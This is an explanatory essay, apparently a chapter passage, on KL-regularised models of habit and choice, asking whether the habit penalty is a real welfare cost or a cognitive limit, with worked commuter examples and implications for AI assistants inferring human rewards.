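# Habit as a real cost or a cognitive limit in KL-regularised models of human behaviour

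## How a KL penalty models the pull of habit

Researchers in economics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence often describe human behaviour as a compromise between reward and habit. In one family of models, a person pursues what is good for them but incurs a penalty that grows the further they depart from what they usually do. These models are called "KL-regularised" because they measure that departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a quantity from information theory. They can predict choices well, but they do not establish whether a person who breaks a habit is any worse off for breaking it. This question matters to anyone who wants to help the person choose, including an AI system that has to infer what people want from what they do.

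### Reward, policy and default

Suppose a commuter drives to work each morning by route A or route B. Out of habit she takes A on nine trips in ten. B is the better road for her, with a reward of 2, while A has a reward of 0. *Reward*, written r, means what a person gains from an outcome, apart from any penalty for how she reached the choice. The unit is arbitrary, and only the difference between the two rewards affects what she does.

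A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The commuter faces one situation with two actions, so the share of trips she makes by B is enough to specify her policy. Her *default policy*, π0, gives her habitual probabilities, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, before she weighs the present rewards. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) review several theories that share this mathematics in *Decision, Inference, and Information*. They describe the default as a person's habitual tendencies "in the absence of deliberation". They hold it fixed, as the commuter example does, but note that a person can also learn a new one.

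KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. If the commuter switched to B for every trip, the divergence from her default would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. If she gave up her occasional trips by B and always took A, it would be ln(1/0.9), or only 0.11 nats. The penalty is therefore much larger for making a rare action routine than for making a routine action universal. Giving any probability to an action whose default probability is zero would make the divergence infinite, so the model never predicts that action.

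### The objective and its solution

The model treats the person as if she were choosing the policy that maximises the *regularised objective*:

E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π0)

E[r] is the expected reward under the policy π. The weight λ (lambda) is a positive number that converts nats into units of reward, and a larger λ means a stronger pull toward habit.

A little algebra gives the best policy. Both terms are averages over the same actions, so they fit under one sum:

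Σ π(a) · [ r(a) − λ · ln( π(a) / π0(a) ) ]

Now define a new policy π\*, which multiplies each default probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π\*(a) = π0(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(a) · exp( r(a)/λ )

Substituting π\* into the sum turns the whole objective into

λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, its value is λ · ln Z, and any other policy falls short by λ times its divergence from π\*. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, reach the same formula by constrained optimisation, in a model of people who use AI assistants. They add that the objective is strictly concave when every action has a positive default probability, so the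 best policy is unique.

With λ = 1, the commuter's Route A keeps its weight of 0.9, because exp(0) = 1, while Route B's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × exp(2), about 0.74. The weights add up to 1.64, so the model predicts that she takes B on 0.74/1.64, or 45%, of her trips, compared with 10% from habit alone and 100% if only reward counted. Her expected reward is 0.45 × 2 = 0.90. The divergence from her default is 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.9), or about 0.41 nats. Her net value is therefore 0.90 − 0.41 = 0.49, which equals ln 1.64, as the formula requires.

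Always taking B would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a net value of −0.30. In the model, this is worse than never deliberating and just following her default, which would give an expected reward of 0.20 with no penalty.

The solution is easier to read in terms of odds:

ln( π\*(B) / π\*(A) ) = ln( π0(B) / π0(A) ) + ( r(B) − r(A) ) / λ

The effects of habit and reward add. The commuter's habit puts the odds at 9 to 1 against B, which is equivalent to a disadvantage of ln 9, or about 2.2 units of reward, when λ = 1. B's 2 extra units of reward nearly cancel this disadvantage, so she chooses the two options almost equally often.

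In the same line, the reward term grows without limit as λ shrinks toward zero. It outweighs the habit, and the person takes the best action every time. As λ grows toward infinity, the reward term shrinks to zero and the person reproduces the default. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) calls these two extremes the perfect optimiser and the "creature of habit". The commuter takes B on 86% of trips when λ is 0.5, on 23% when it is 2, and on 12% when it is 10, barely above her habitual 10%. Her net value falls from 2, the reward of the better road, to 0.20, the expected reward of her habit, as λ rises from zero to infinity.

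### Where the form comes from

The study of behaviour took the formula from more than one source, including control theory. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) considered a system with passive dynamics, meaning the way it behaves when nobody controls it. A controller can change this behaviour in any way, but incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and passive behaviour. One of his examples is close to the commuter's case. A fair coin incurs a cost of 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the controller can bias the coin by incurring a control cost. The best bias leaves a 27% chance of heads. The controller could rule out heads altogether, but the control cost would be greater than the saving.

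Todorov gave two reasons for choosing this penalty, neither of which concerns human welfare. The main reason was that it makes planning easier to compute. Planning over many steps normally means solving an equation in which the best action now depends on the best action at every later step. With a KL penalty that equation becomes linear, and a computer can solve it far faster. He also argued that the penalty is a sensible way to measure control energy, since in continuous systems it reduces to the quadratic measure that engineers already use.

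Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun arrived at the same expression from the theory of bounded rationality, which studies how agents decide when time and computing power are scarce. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) they presented the penalty as the cost of moving from an initial default policy to a better one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, then derived the cost from three postulates about what it takes to pass from one state of information to another. The cost must depend only on probabilities. It must add up across steps, so that a change made in two stages costs the same as a change made in one. And reaching a less probable state must cost more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, and averaging that logarithm over a person's choices yields the KL penalty. (They write the weight as 1/β, so that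 a large β corresponds to a small λ.)

Their physical picture is a molecule in a box. Squeezing the molecule into a smaller part of the box takes work that grows with the logarithm of the compression. For a decision-maker, they allow the cost to be measured in dollars, time or any scale of effort. The postulates thus fix the shape of the penalty, but not its units or whether the person feels it at all.

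The KL form remains one hypothesis about people among several. For instance, *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown* treats departure from a habitual default and accumulated control effort as rival explanations of what makes self-control costly, to be decided between using data.

### What the model predicts

In neuroscience, *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses the penalty in a model of planning. Some of the clearest predictive evidence comes from games, where researchers have records of millions of human decisions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with neural networks trained to imitate human players. An imitation network serves as the default policy because it captures what people usually do in a position.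 A search algorithm then looks ahead for better moves, with a penalty for departing from that policy.

In chess, a network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 correctly predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search with a moderate pull toward the network's predictions raised accuracy to 54.3%. With the weakest pull tested, accuracy fell to 52.4%, below the network alone. As one would expect from the KL model, a mixture of habit and foresight predicted people better than habit alone or foresight with too little habit. The 1.1-point gain is small but many times the standard error of about 0.1 points.

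For Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, Jacob and colleagues built an algorithm called piKL that explicitly subtracts λ times the KL divergence. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did, though no better, and scored 1.4 times as much in play. The higher score came from adding search. Search with no penalty also scored well but predicted people poorly, so the penalty with λ at 0.1 served to keep the predictions accurate. The researchers also found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little. Any reasonable pull toward human play seemed to work, including the chess algorithm's, which implicitly measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the default to the new policy.

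These results support the model as a description of behaviour, at least for skilled players and with a default learned from many people instead of one. None of the accuracy figures depends on whether a chess player suffers by making an unusual move. A good fit to choices is compatible with both of the interpretations that Gottwald and Braun (2020) distinguish in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. The optimisation may represent what the agent really does while reasoning (the mechanistic interpretation), or it may be only a tool for arriving at probabilities that describe the agent's behaviour (the "as if" interpretation).

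### As-if cost and normative share

Economists have found the same gap in their own models. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and Mistakes*, give the example of people who tend to pick options near the top of a list. An economist can explain this by assuming that each further option is tiring to consider. That may be true, or people may only behave as though it were, and reading the whole list would leave them no worse off, or only slightly worse off. An *as-if cost* is a cost that must be assumed to explain behaviour, whether or not incurring it makes anyone worse off. Goldin and Reck point out that a forecaster can usually ignore whether people are actually worse off, but the best policy for a government or an employer often depends on it.

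In the commuter's case the as-if cost is the KL penalty, λ · KL(π‖π0). To ask how much of it is real, write her welfare as

W(π) = E[r] − φ · λ · KL(π‖π0)

where φ (phi), the *normative share*, is the fraction of the as-if cost that truly lowers her welfare. It runs from 0, when none of the penalty is a loss to her, to 1, when all of it is. The parameter adapts one that Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, introduced in their work on default options such as preset pension contributions. Their version differs in one respect. They charge a fixed amount for any choice other than the default, while the KL penalty rises by degrees as the policy moves away from habit.

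Different explanations of the same behaviour imply different values of the share. The share is 1 if someone avoids a real effort and judges its size correctly, and between 0 and 1 if they overestimate it. It is 0 if they never thought of reconsidering. Goldin and Reck allow that it could exceed 1, for example when people fail to notice part of the cost of switching.

The value of φ does not affect the commuter's predicted behaviour. She takes B on 45% of trips whatever it is, because λ alone governs her choices. It does change which policy is best for her:

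| Policy | Trips by B | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Welfare if φ = 0 | Welfare if φ = 0.5 | Welfare if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the default | 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Predicted behaviour | 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Always take B | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.85 | −0.30 |

Suppose someone moved her from her predicted behaviour to always choosing B. She would gain 1.10 units of reward and add 1.89 nats of divergence. The move makes her better off if φ × 1.89 is less than 1.10, which means φ is below about 0.58, and worse off if φ is above that. This threshold is specific to the example. It would fall to about 0.34 if B were better by only 1 unit and rise to about 0.71 if B were better by 3 units.

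It also applies only to a complete switch. At her predicted policy, the commuter takes B often enough that the extra reward from taking it slightly more often would exactly equal the extra penalty. If only part of the penalty is a real cost, a small further shift toward B must therefore help her, however close φ is to 1. When φ equals 1, no shift helps, because her behaviour already maximises her welfare.

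An *assistant*, meaning an AI system that acts for or advises a person whose reward it must infer, has to take a position on φ. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and the assistant needs the penalty to do it correctly. An assistant that knew the commuter's default and her λ could work backwards from her 45% to the correct difference of 2 units. One that ignored her habit would see 55% of trips going to A and conclude that she slightly prefers it. Once it has inferred the reward, the assistant still has to choose what to maximise on her behalf. For example, the assistant of Zhu and colleagues predicts which proposals the user will accept by including in its model of the user a penalty for proposals that are far from the current design and so hard to evaluate. Its own goal, however, is the value of the finished design to the user,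 with nothing subtracted for the effort of evaluating proposals, which in the terms used here sets φ to 0.

Whether that is right depends on what the penalty represents, and there are three main readings. It may be a real cost to people, in which case switching to B takes effort and disrupts the commuter's routine, and φ is close to 1. It may reflect a limit on what she can work out for herself, in which case an assistant can find the better route for her with little or no loss, and φ is close to 0. Or her habit may reflect knowledge about good choices, such as what route B is like in winter, in which case the estimate of 2 units is in doubt and the penalty partly makes up for what the estimate omits.

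## The view that the penalty is a cost people bear

On the most literal reading, the KL penalty is something the person loses by departing from habit, such as time, energy, comfort or attention. The normative share φ is then close to 1. The clearest support for this reading comes from control engineering, where pushing a system off its natural course often uses up something measurable.

### The engineer's price for control

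A controller has to push a system to make it do anything other than drift, and pushing takes fuel or power. One of Todorov's examples of a control problem is a computer running a jet engine on as little fuel as possible.

For some systems, KL divergence matches control energy exactly. Suppose random jolts spread a cart's velocity into a bell curve with variance hσ² over a short time h. A steady push of strength u shifts the centre of the curve by hu and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence between the shifted curve and the original is hu²/(2σ²). This is proportional to the duration of the push times the square of its strength, which is the usual quadratic measure of energy in engineering. *Minimum Power to Maintain a Nonequilibrium Distribution of a Markov Chain* (2019) gives a related result from physics, in which a KL divergence is a lower bound on the work needed to hold a system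 away from the distribution it would otherwise settle into.

However, the penalty also depends on the noise variance σ², unlike the reading on a fuel gauge. Todorov lists as a limitation of his method that the control cost is large when the noise is small. The same push on the same cart has a larger KL penalty if the cart was steadier to begin with.

Some engineers have extended the idea from machines to the people who own them. *Markovian Decentralized Ensemble Control for Demand Response* (Peng, Mieth and colleagues, 2022) models programmes that pay electricity customers to shift their consumption away from peak hours. Each household has a default pattern of consumption, and any departure from it causes "discomfort", which the model measures as a price per nat multiplied by the KL divergence. The controller minimises the electricity bill plus this discomfort, which sets φ to 1 by definition.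 *Stochastic and Distributionally Robust Load Ensemble Control* (2019) treats heating and cooling devices in the same way and, like Todorov's work, favours KL partly because it makes the best policy easy to derive.

The KL divergence may only loosely match what a household feels. Suppose an air conditioner runs half the time in a certain hour. Cutting that to 10% or raising it to 90% gives the same divergence, 0.37 nats, but on a hot afternoon the household would hardly find the two equally unpleasant. Peng and colleagues also point out that buildings hold their temperature for a while, so devices can shift their power use without causing much discomfort. The KL divergence could then be large while the real cost stayed small.

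### Ortega and Braun's axioms

A person choosing a route to work uses little extra energy by changing her mind, so calling the penalty a cost in her case requires a reason why choosing should use up resources at all. Ortega and Braun argue that every decision-maker is a physical system, so a change in what it is disposed to do is also a change in its physical state, which uses up resources. Deciding also takes time. They remark that an antelope that compared every possible escape path before running would probably be eaten before it had finished.

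The three postulates, or axioms, of their 2012 paper have an exact form. Write ρ(A|B) for the cost of going from a state in which B holds to one in which A holds as well, and p(A|B) for the probability of A given B. Then:

- **Probability alone:** ρ(A|B) = f(p(A|B)) for a single function f.
- **Additivity:** ρ(A∩B|C) = ρ(A|C) + ρ(B|A∩C).
- **Rarity:** ρ(A|B) > ρ(C|D) whenever p(A|B) < p(C|D).

Probabilities multiply along a sequence of steps, while costs have to add, so f must turn products into sums and can only be a logarithm, f(p) = −λ ln p for some positive λ. Suppose the commuter leaves early on one day in five, and takes route B on half of those days and never otherwise. When λ is 1, committing to an early start costs ln 5, or 1.61, and then committing to B costs ln 2, or 0.69. The total is 2.30, which is also the cost of committing to B directly from its habitual probability of 0.1.

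The value of λ remains open, and Ortega and Braun illustrate how much depends on it with four examples: a molecule in the top or bottom half of a box, a coin showing heads or tails, a door open or shut, and a train facing north or south. If the starting probabilities are the same, setting any of these to a chosen state fixes the same amount of information. But turning a train around takes more work than turning over a coin, so each device has its own factor for converting information into work. The same should hold for people. Changing the radio station and changing the route could involve equal divergences but very different amounts of effort, and a model with one λ for both would misstate the effort for at least one of them.

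In their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun started from utility instead. They required that gains in utility depend only on choice probabilities, that gains add across steps, and that a decision-maker give more probability to options with more utility. Again, only a logarithm meets these requirements, so the gain equals a constant times the logarithm of the probability. They call this a unique conversion law between utility and information, and it lets a modeller subtract information costs from rewards in a common unit.

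The requirement about probability is a strong assumption to use in settling φ. If the commuter takes route A mostly because she never thinks about it, the axiom still implies that A is more desirable in proportion to how often she takes it. This is reasonable for an agent who chooses her probabilities deliberately, but the dispute is about whether habitual behaviour is deliberate in this way.

Additivity is also open to question. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, replace it with a weaker condition. When the default makes all options equally likely, a cost must rise whenever probability moves from a less likely option to a more likely one, and they generalise this to other defaults. KL is one of many functions that satisfy the condition. Under some of the others, but not under KL, a person can save effort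 by breaking a decision into stages, for instance by choosing a type of restaurant and then a restaurant. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL may therefore represent the processing cost that remains after a decision-maker has found the most efficient procedure. People rarely have the most efficient procedure, so on this view their effort could well exceed the KL figure.

### Control costs in economics

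Economists reached similar formulas by thinking about mistakes. In Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (2002), a decision-maker must make an effort to bring about any outcome she wants, and the disutility of that effort is subtracted from what she gains. For a particular disutility function, which the paper characterises with its own axioms, the result is the multinomial logit, the standard formula in economics for choices among separate options. Their earlier version, *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), describes the effort more concretely, as what it takes to avoid mistakes in carrying out a choice.

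The logit is the KL solution for a person whose default gives every option the same probability. With this default, a λ of 1 and a 2-unit advantage for route B, the commuter would take B on 88% of trips. The other 12% are mistakes, and eliminating them would cost her more than she would gain. In *Rational Imprecision*, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) call such people "rationally imprecise" and measure the cost of reducing mistakes by the reduction in Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

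In these models φ is 1 by construction, because the disutility is part of what the person is trying to maximise. A slip is a mistake only in the sense that she would have preferred the other option if precision carried no disutility. The models give an intelligible account of why someone might bear a real cost of control, but they do not by themselves explain habit, because a uniform default favours no action over another.

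### What the cost could consist of

Leaving a habit might cost a person something in three ways. She may have to think about what to do, she may have to do something harder than usual, or she may have to give up a routine that she values for itself. The KL penalty could plausibly measure some of these better than others, and it helps to split it in two:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln( 1/π0(a) ) − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a)

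The sum penalises unfamiliarity. It is an average over her actions, and it is higher for actions she rarely takes. H(π) is the entropy of her new policy. Subtracting it makes the penalty larger for more predictable policies, which is the cost of precision in the economists' models.

**The effort of deciding** is the best candidate. The divergence reflects how much information a person must take in to act differently from how she would have acted without thinking. When the right answer varies across many decisions, a person whose actions track it closely has probably thought more, and her average divergence from a fixed default will usually be larger too. But the divergence measures effort poorly for a single decision. If the commuter studies both routes for an hour and settles on A for good, her divergence is 0.11 nats. If she settles on B instead, it is 2.30, though the hour was equally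 tiring. She also needs to study the routes only once, whereas the model subtracts the penalty on every trip until her default changes.

**The effort of carrying out a new action** matches the penalty in some cases. Practice makes frequent actions easier, so an action may be hard partly because it is rare, and the penalty would capture that. Other difficulties don't depend on frequency, such as the paperwork involved in changing health insurance, which Goldin and Reck mention. The form takes the same time to fill in whether a person had a 10% or a 0.1% chance of switching, but the divergence for a definite switch is 2.3 nats in the first case and 6.9 in the second. A fixed penalty on the action would describe the paperwork better.

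**The loss of a valued routine** fits the penalty worst. The charge for unfamiliarity is ln 9, or 2.2 units, higher per trip on route B than on route A, which could be read as the commuter's attachment to A. But people do many things daily without caring about them, and some of the routines they value most, such as an annual family holiday, are rare. The precision part of the penalty weakens this reading further. If she gave up B altogether, she would be keeping to her routine more faithfully than ever, yet the penalty would rise from zero to 0.11. Attachment alone also could not explain her behaviour. If she simply lost 2.2 units of pleasure each time she took B and gained 2 units from the better road, she would never take B, but in the model she takes it on 45% of trips.

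The distinction matters for an assistant because it can take over much of the deciding and some of the carrying out, but it cannot live through a change of routine in someone's place. In the electricity programmes, for example, a controller decides when the air conditioner runs and operates it. Any remaining loss to the household is discomfort or disruption, which is where the KL divergence is least justified as a measure.

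### What follows if the cost is fully real

If φ is 1 and the commuter knows the rewards and her own costs, her behaviour already maximises her welfare. Moving her entirely to route B would then lower her welfare by 0.80, even though B is the better road.

Goldin and Reck draw the same conclusion about health insurance. People sometimes stay in a plan that is worse than another in every respect, and a regulator could abolish the worse plan. If the costs of switching are fully real, abolishing it can only hurt the people in it, because anyone who expected to gain from searching and switching would have done so already.

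Gentler measures do little better, because of the envelope theorem. When a person has chosen the best policy available to her, a small change in that policy barely changes her welfare, just as a small step from the flat top of a hill barely changes your elevation. So when her circumstances change slightly, nearly all of the effect on her welfare comes from that change itself rather than from how she adjusts her behaviour.

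Suppose a city pays the commuter 0.1 for each trip by B. Her use of B rises from 45.1% to 47.6% of trips, and her net value rises by 0.0463. Of this, 0.0451 is payment for trips she would have made by B anyway, and the extra trips are worth only about 0.0012 to her. The table gives her gain minus what the city pays, per trip to work, for this payment and for one ten times as large.

| Payment per trip by B | Trips by B | Paid out | Net gain if φ = 1 | Net gain if φ = 0 |
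|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.6% | 0.0476 | −0.0012 | +0.0497 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.691 | −0.117 | +0.479 |

If the penalty is a real cost, the scheme loses money overall, and raising the payment tenfold makes the loss almost a hundred times greater. If none of the penalty is real, the same change in behaviour is a clear gain, because each extra trip gives B 2 units that she was mistakenly forgoing. Goldin and Reck apply this reasoning to the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit that many eligible people never claim. Some of the obstacles to claiming are real, such as preparers' fees, record-keeping and a higher risk of audit. Persuading a few more people to claim does them almost no good to the extent that these obstacles explain why they had not claimed, but it helps them substantially if they had forgotten that the credit exists.

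These calculations count only the commuter and the city's budget. A city might still want fewer cars on route A for the sake of other drivers, just as a power company may accept some discomfort in homes to prevent a blackout.

An assistant that accepts φ = 1 should therefore leave the person's choices alone and work on what she is choosing between. It has three ways to help:

- **Lowering the cost.** Here the envelope theorem works in the assistant's favour, since a lower cost is a direct change in her circumstances. If a clear map cut the commuter's λ from 1 to 0.9, she would gain about 0.046, nearly the same as from the payment of 0.1 per trip, and nobody would have to pay her.
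- **Adding information.** The argument that she already chooses best assumes that she knows the rewards. If she believed B was better by only 1 unit, she would take it on 23% of trips. Telling her that the true figure is 2 would raise her welfare by about 0.10, provided that listening costs her less than that.
- **Doing the work itself.** If all of her cost were the effort of planning and driving, and a self-driving car took over both, she could use B every day and keep the full reward of 2 instead of her present net value of 0.49.

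The penalty may be entirely real for someone acting alone and still have little place in the objective of an assistant that acts for her. Even at φ = 1, the assistant should count only the costs she would still bear given the way it helps her.

### Whether anyone incurs the cost

An obvious objection to the axiomatic argument is that it establishes what form the cost takes if there is one, but not that a particular person incurs it.

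The physical argument is meant to close this gap, but the energy involved is far too small. For the molecule in a box, the work per nat is the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, the commuter's 2.30 nats come to about 10⁻²⁰ joules, whereas a gram of sugar supplies more than 10,000 joules. If she does lose something comparable in value to a better road, almost all of the loss must come from another source, such as time or tiredness, and we can't work out its size from the molecule. Gottwald and Braun (2019) state that a "resource" in such models need not be something a decision-maker really consumes. It can be the number of samples an algorithm draws or the number of data points available to it. The same formula also arises when there is a limit on how far a person can depart from habit, with no penalty for departures within it.

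Defenders of the cost reading can answer that everybody knows from experience that thinking takes time and effort, and that they need the axioms only to measure it. This is fair, but they still have to show that the measure tracks something people lose. Brain imaging provides suggestive evidence. Kawakita, Kamiya and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge*, analysed scans of 937 people, treating the brain's activity at rest as the default. The KL divergence needed to move from rest to a task was larger for the harder of two memory tasks. But the divergence is a statistic of activity patterns, and a person can find a task difficult without being worse off for doing it. Laboratory tests of what people will give up to avoid mental effort bear more directly on φ.

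## The view that the penalty reflects a limit on thinking

The commuter may stay close to her habit because she can only think through so much before she leaves the house. Thinking further would not hurt her, but she can't do it. On this view, the KL divergence measures how far thinking can move her away from what she would have done without it, and φ is close to 0.

### A ceiling and a price give the same policy

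Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a decision-maker who starts from a default strategy and has only enough resources to move a certain distance from it. In symbols, the person chooses π to

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ K

where K is her *capacity limit* in nats. Reward counts in full and nothing is subtracted from it.

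Grau-Moya and colleagues then rewrite this as the familiar problem with a penalty. The step takes only a few lines to justify. Let π\* be the best policy when each nat has a price of λ, and set K equal to the divergence of π\*. Now take any other policy π that respects the ceiling. Since π\* is best under the penalty,

E[r under π] − λ · KL(π‖π0) ≤ E[r under π\*] − λ · K

and moving the divergence to the other side gives

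E[r under π] ≤ E[r under π\*] − λ · (K − KL(π‖π0))

The bracketed term can't be negative, because π stays within the ceiling. So π's reward is no higher than π\*'s, and π\* is also the best policy under the ceiling.

At λ = 1, the commuter's divergence from habit was 0.41 nats. A commuter who faces no penalty for departing from habit but can't diverge from it by more than 0.41 nats therefore also takes B on 45% of trips.

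Under a ceiling, λ is a *shadow price*, the extra reward per nat that the commuter would gain from slightly more capacity. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, derive it as the slope of the curve of maximum attainable reward against capacity. Another 0.01 nats would let her take B on 45.6% of trips instead of 45.1%, which is worth 0.01 units of reward, so her shadow price is 1. This does not mean she loses one unit of reward for each nat she already uses, just as a removal firm with one van might value room for another cubic metre at £20 without losing £20 for each cubic metre it already carries.

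| Capacity K (nats) | Trips by B | λ | Welfare if K is a ceiling | Welfare if λ is a price she pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 23% | 2 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.41 | 45% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 1.58 | 86% | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.92 |
| 2.30 or more | 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The match holds for only one set of rewards at a time. If B were better by 3 units instead of 2, a strict ceiling would keep the commuter's chance of choosing B at 45%, and her shadow price would rise to 1.5. With a fixed price of 1, that chance would rise to 69%.

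A researcher who uses the word "cost" may mean either a real cost or a cognitive limit. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* defines a "cognitive cost" and then puts a capacity limit on the same quantity. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, define a limited decision-maker by a ceiling on the KL divergence, but also call the divergence a "complexity cost".

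### Signs of a limit in people

Lai and Gershman looked for such a limit in 200 people who did three learning tasks online. Each person saw a picture, pressed one of three keys, usually with two seconds to respond, and found out whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured how strongly the choice of key depended on the picture, using the average KL divergence between a person's choices for each picture and their choices overall. They call this *policy complexity*.

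Average complexity was about the same in the control conditions of all three tasks, and people with high complexity in one task tended to have it in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. Both results are what we would expect if each person had their own limit. But complexity fell under time pressure, and Lai and Gershman acknowledge that people may have chosen how much effort to put into the whole session. Their best-fitting model combined a capacity limit with a level of reward at which a person is content to stop improving.

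Their measure also creates a difficulty for the commuter's case, because it compares her choices with her own average, and a person who takes B every day therefore has a complexity of zero. A limit of this sort makes it hard to tailor behaviour to changing circumstances, but not to replace one fixed routine with another. It can keep the commuter at 45% only if the better road varies from day to day, or if her default lags behind what she now has reason to do. Piray and Daw's model of planning explains why the brain might rely on a default and how that default could become outdated.

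### Why planning needs a shortcut

In a maze, the value of each turning depends on the turnings you take later. Write v(s) for the value of being at place s, meaning the total reward to come if every later choice is the best one. Then

v(s) = r(s) + max v(s′)

where s′ ranges over the places within one step of s. The maximum is what makes this hard. Nobody can fill in the value of one place without knowing the best choice at the next, and a search through every possibility grows explosively. Twenty junctions with two turnings each give more than a million routes.

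One solution is to assume a fixed rule for all later choices, such as turning at random. The maximum then becomes an average, and the equations become linear and easy to solve. But the resulting values assume that you keep following that rule instead of choosing the best option. Suppose a left turn leads to a junction with exits worth 3 and 0, and a right turn leads to one where both exits are worth 2. Left is better, because you can pick the exit worth 3. If you turn at random after that, however, left is worth 1.5 on average and right is worth 2, so right looks better.

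Piray and Daw borrow Todorov's solution. With a KL penalty at each step, the best achievable value has the same λ · ln Z form as in the commuter's one-step problem:

v(s) = r(s) + λ · ln Σ π0(s′|s) · exp( v(s′)/λ )

Dividing by λ and taking the exponential of both sides, with z(s) standing for exp(v(s)/λ), leaves

z(s) = exp( r(s)/λ ) · Σ π0(s′|s) · z(s′)

Each z is now a fixed weighted sum of the others, so the equations are linear again. They still give extra weight to good options, because the exponential makes large values dominate the average. In the two-junction example, with λ = 1 and an even default, left is worth 2.36 and right 2, so the method recommends left.

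For a whole maze the solution is

exp(v/λ) = M · P · exp(r/λ)

Here r lists the rewards at the possible goals, and P gives the default probability of stepping from each place straight to each goal. M, the *default representation*, records how close every place is to every other under the default policy, taking travel costs into account. Because M does not depend on what the goals are worth, a brain that had stored M could respond to a change in the goals by redoing one multiplication, with no new search.

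Piray and Daw tested the method on a tree of choices seven levels deep with random costs, where it came close to the best possible result on average. In a 10 × 10 maze, it found the shortest path between every pair of places. Studies of rats provide indirect evidence that brains store something like M. Grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves about, changed their pattern when walls forced rats to run back and forth through a hairpin maze, but not when rats learned to run the same course in an open space. This fits a map built on a stable default, but not one built on the animal's current behaviour.

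### A penalty for the sake of computation

Piray and Daw note that the formula suits a rocket burning fuel, but they use it to approximate the original problem, in which only reward counts. They write that departures from the default are penalised "for computational reasons of facilitating planning, rather than energetic ones". The control cost is just the difference between the exact and approximate answers.

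*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the default representation to artificial agents, gives the same computational reason for the penalty.

This is the clearest case for a φ of 0. The person wants reward, and the penalty comes only from the method she uses to pursue it, so counting it as a loss to her would be a mistake.

A λ near zero would give almost exact answers, but Piray and Daw argue that the brain cannot set it that low. The method multiplies very small numbers, the chances of reaching distant places, by very large ones, the exponentials of rewards. With a λ of 0.1, a reward of 5 becomes exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. Neurons are limited in how fast and how precisely they can fire, so λ has to be large enough to keep the numbers within range. Piray and Daw had the same problem on their own computer, and raised λ to 10 in some simulations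 to stop the exponentials overflowing. On this account, λ depends on the precision of the hardware and does not measure how unpleasant a change of habit is.

### How the shortcut produces habits

The method works with many defaults, including one that treats every option alike. But if a person's choices are regular, a default that reflects them gives a better approximation, so Piray and Daw update the default from the agent's past choices. Each time the simulated agent makes a move, that move's default probability rises by 1% of its distance from certainty, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Under this rule, a commuter who starts with an even default between two routes and takes route A 800 times in a row would end up with a default of exactly 90% for route A and 10% for the other.

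They trained an agent in this way for 1,000 episodes in a building with four rooms, always with the goal in the same spot, and then moved the goal. When the new goal was in the same room, the overtrained agent did better than one with an even default, since most of the old route was still right. When the new goal was in a different room, the overtrained agent did worse and tended to go into the old room first, as a person might drive toward a former workplace.

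The Stroop task works similarly. People see a colour word printed in ink of a different colour and must name the ink colour. Reading is the more practised response, so Piray and Daw gave colour naming a default probability of 0.2. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and a λ of 1, the formula predicts that people will name the colour correctly 65% of the time, compared with 97% if the task were to read the word. Doubling the reward raises the predicted rate for colour naming to 93%, and in experiments people also make fewer errors when money is at stake.

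These simulations show that a planning shortcut is enough to produce habits and slips, but not that it is their actual cause. Piray and Daw point out that the penalty alone produces these biases, with or without planning. Their account has the advantage of also explaining how people and animals replan so flexibly, which a penalty for breaking habits would not explain by itself.

### An assistant with its own computing power

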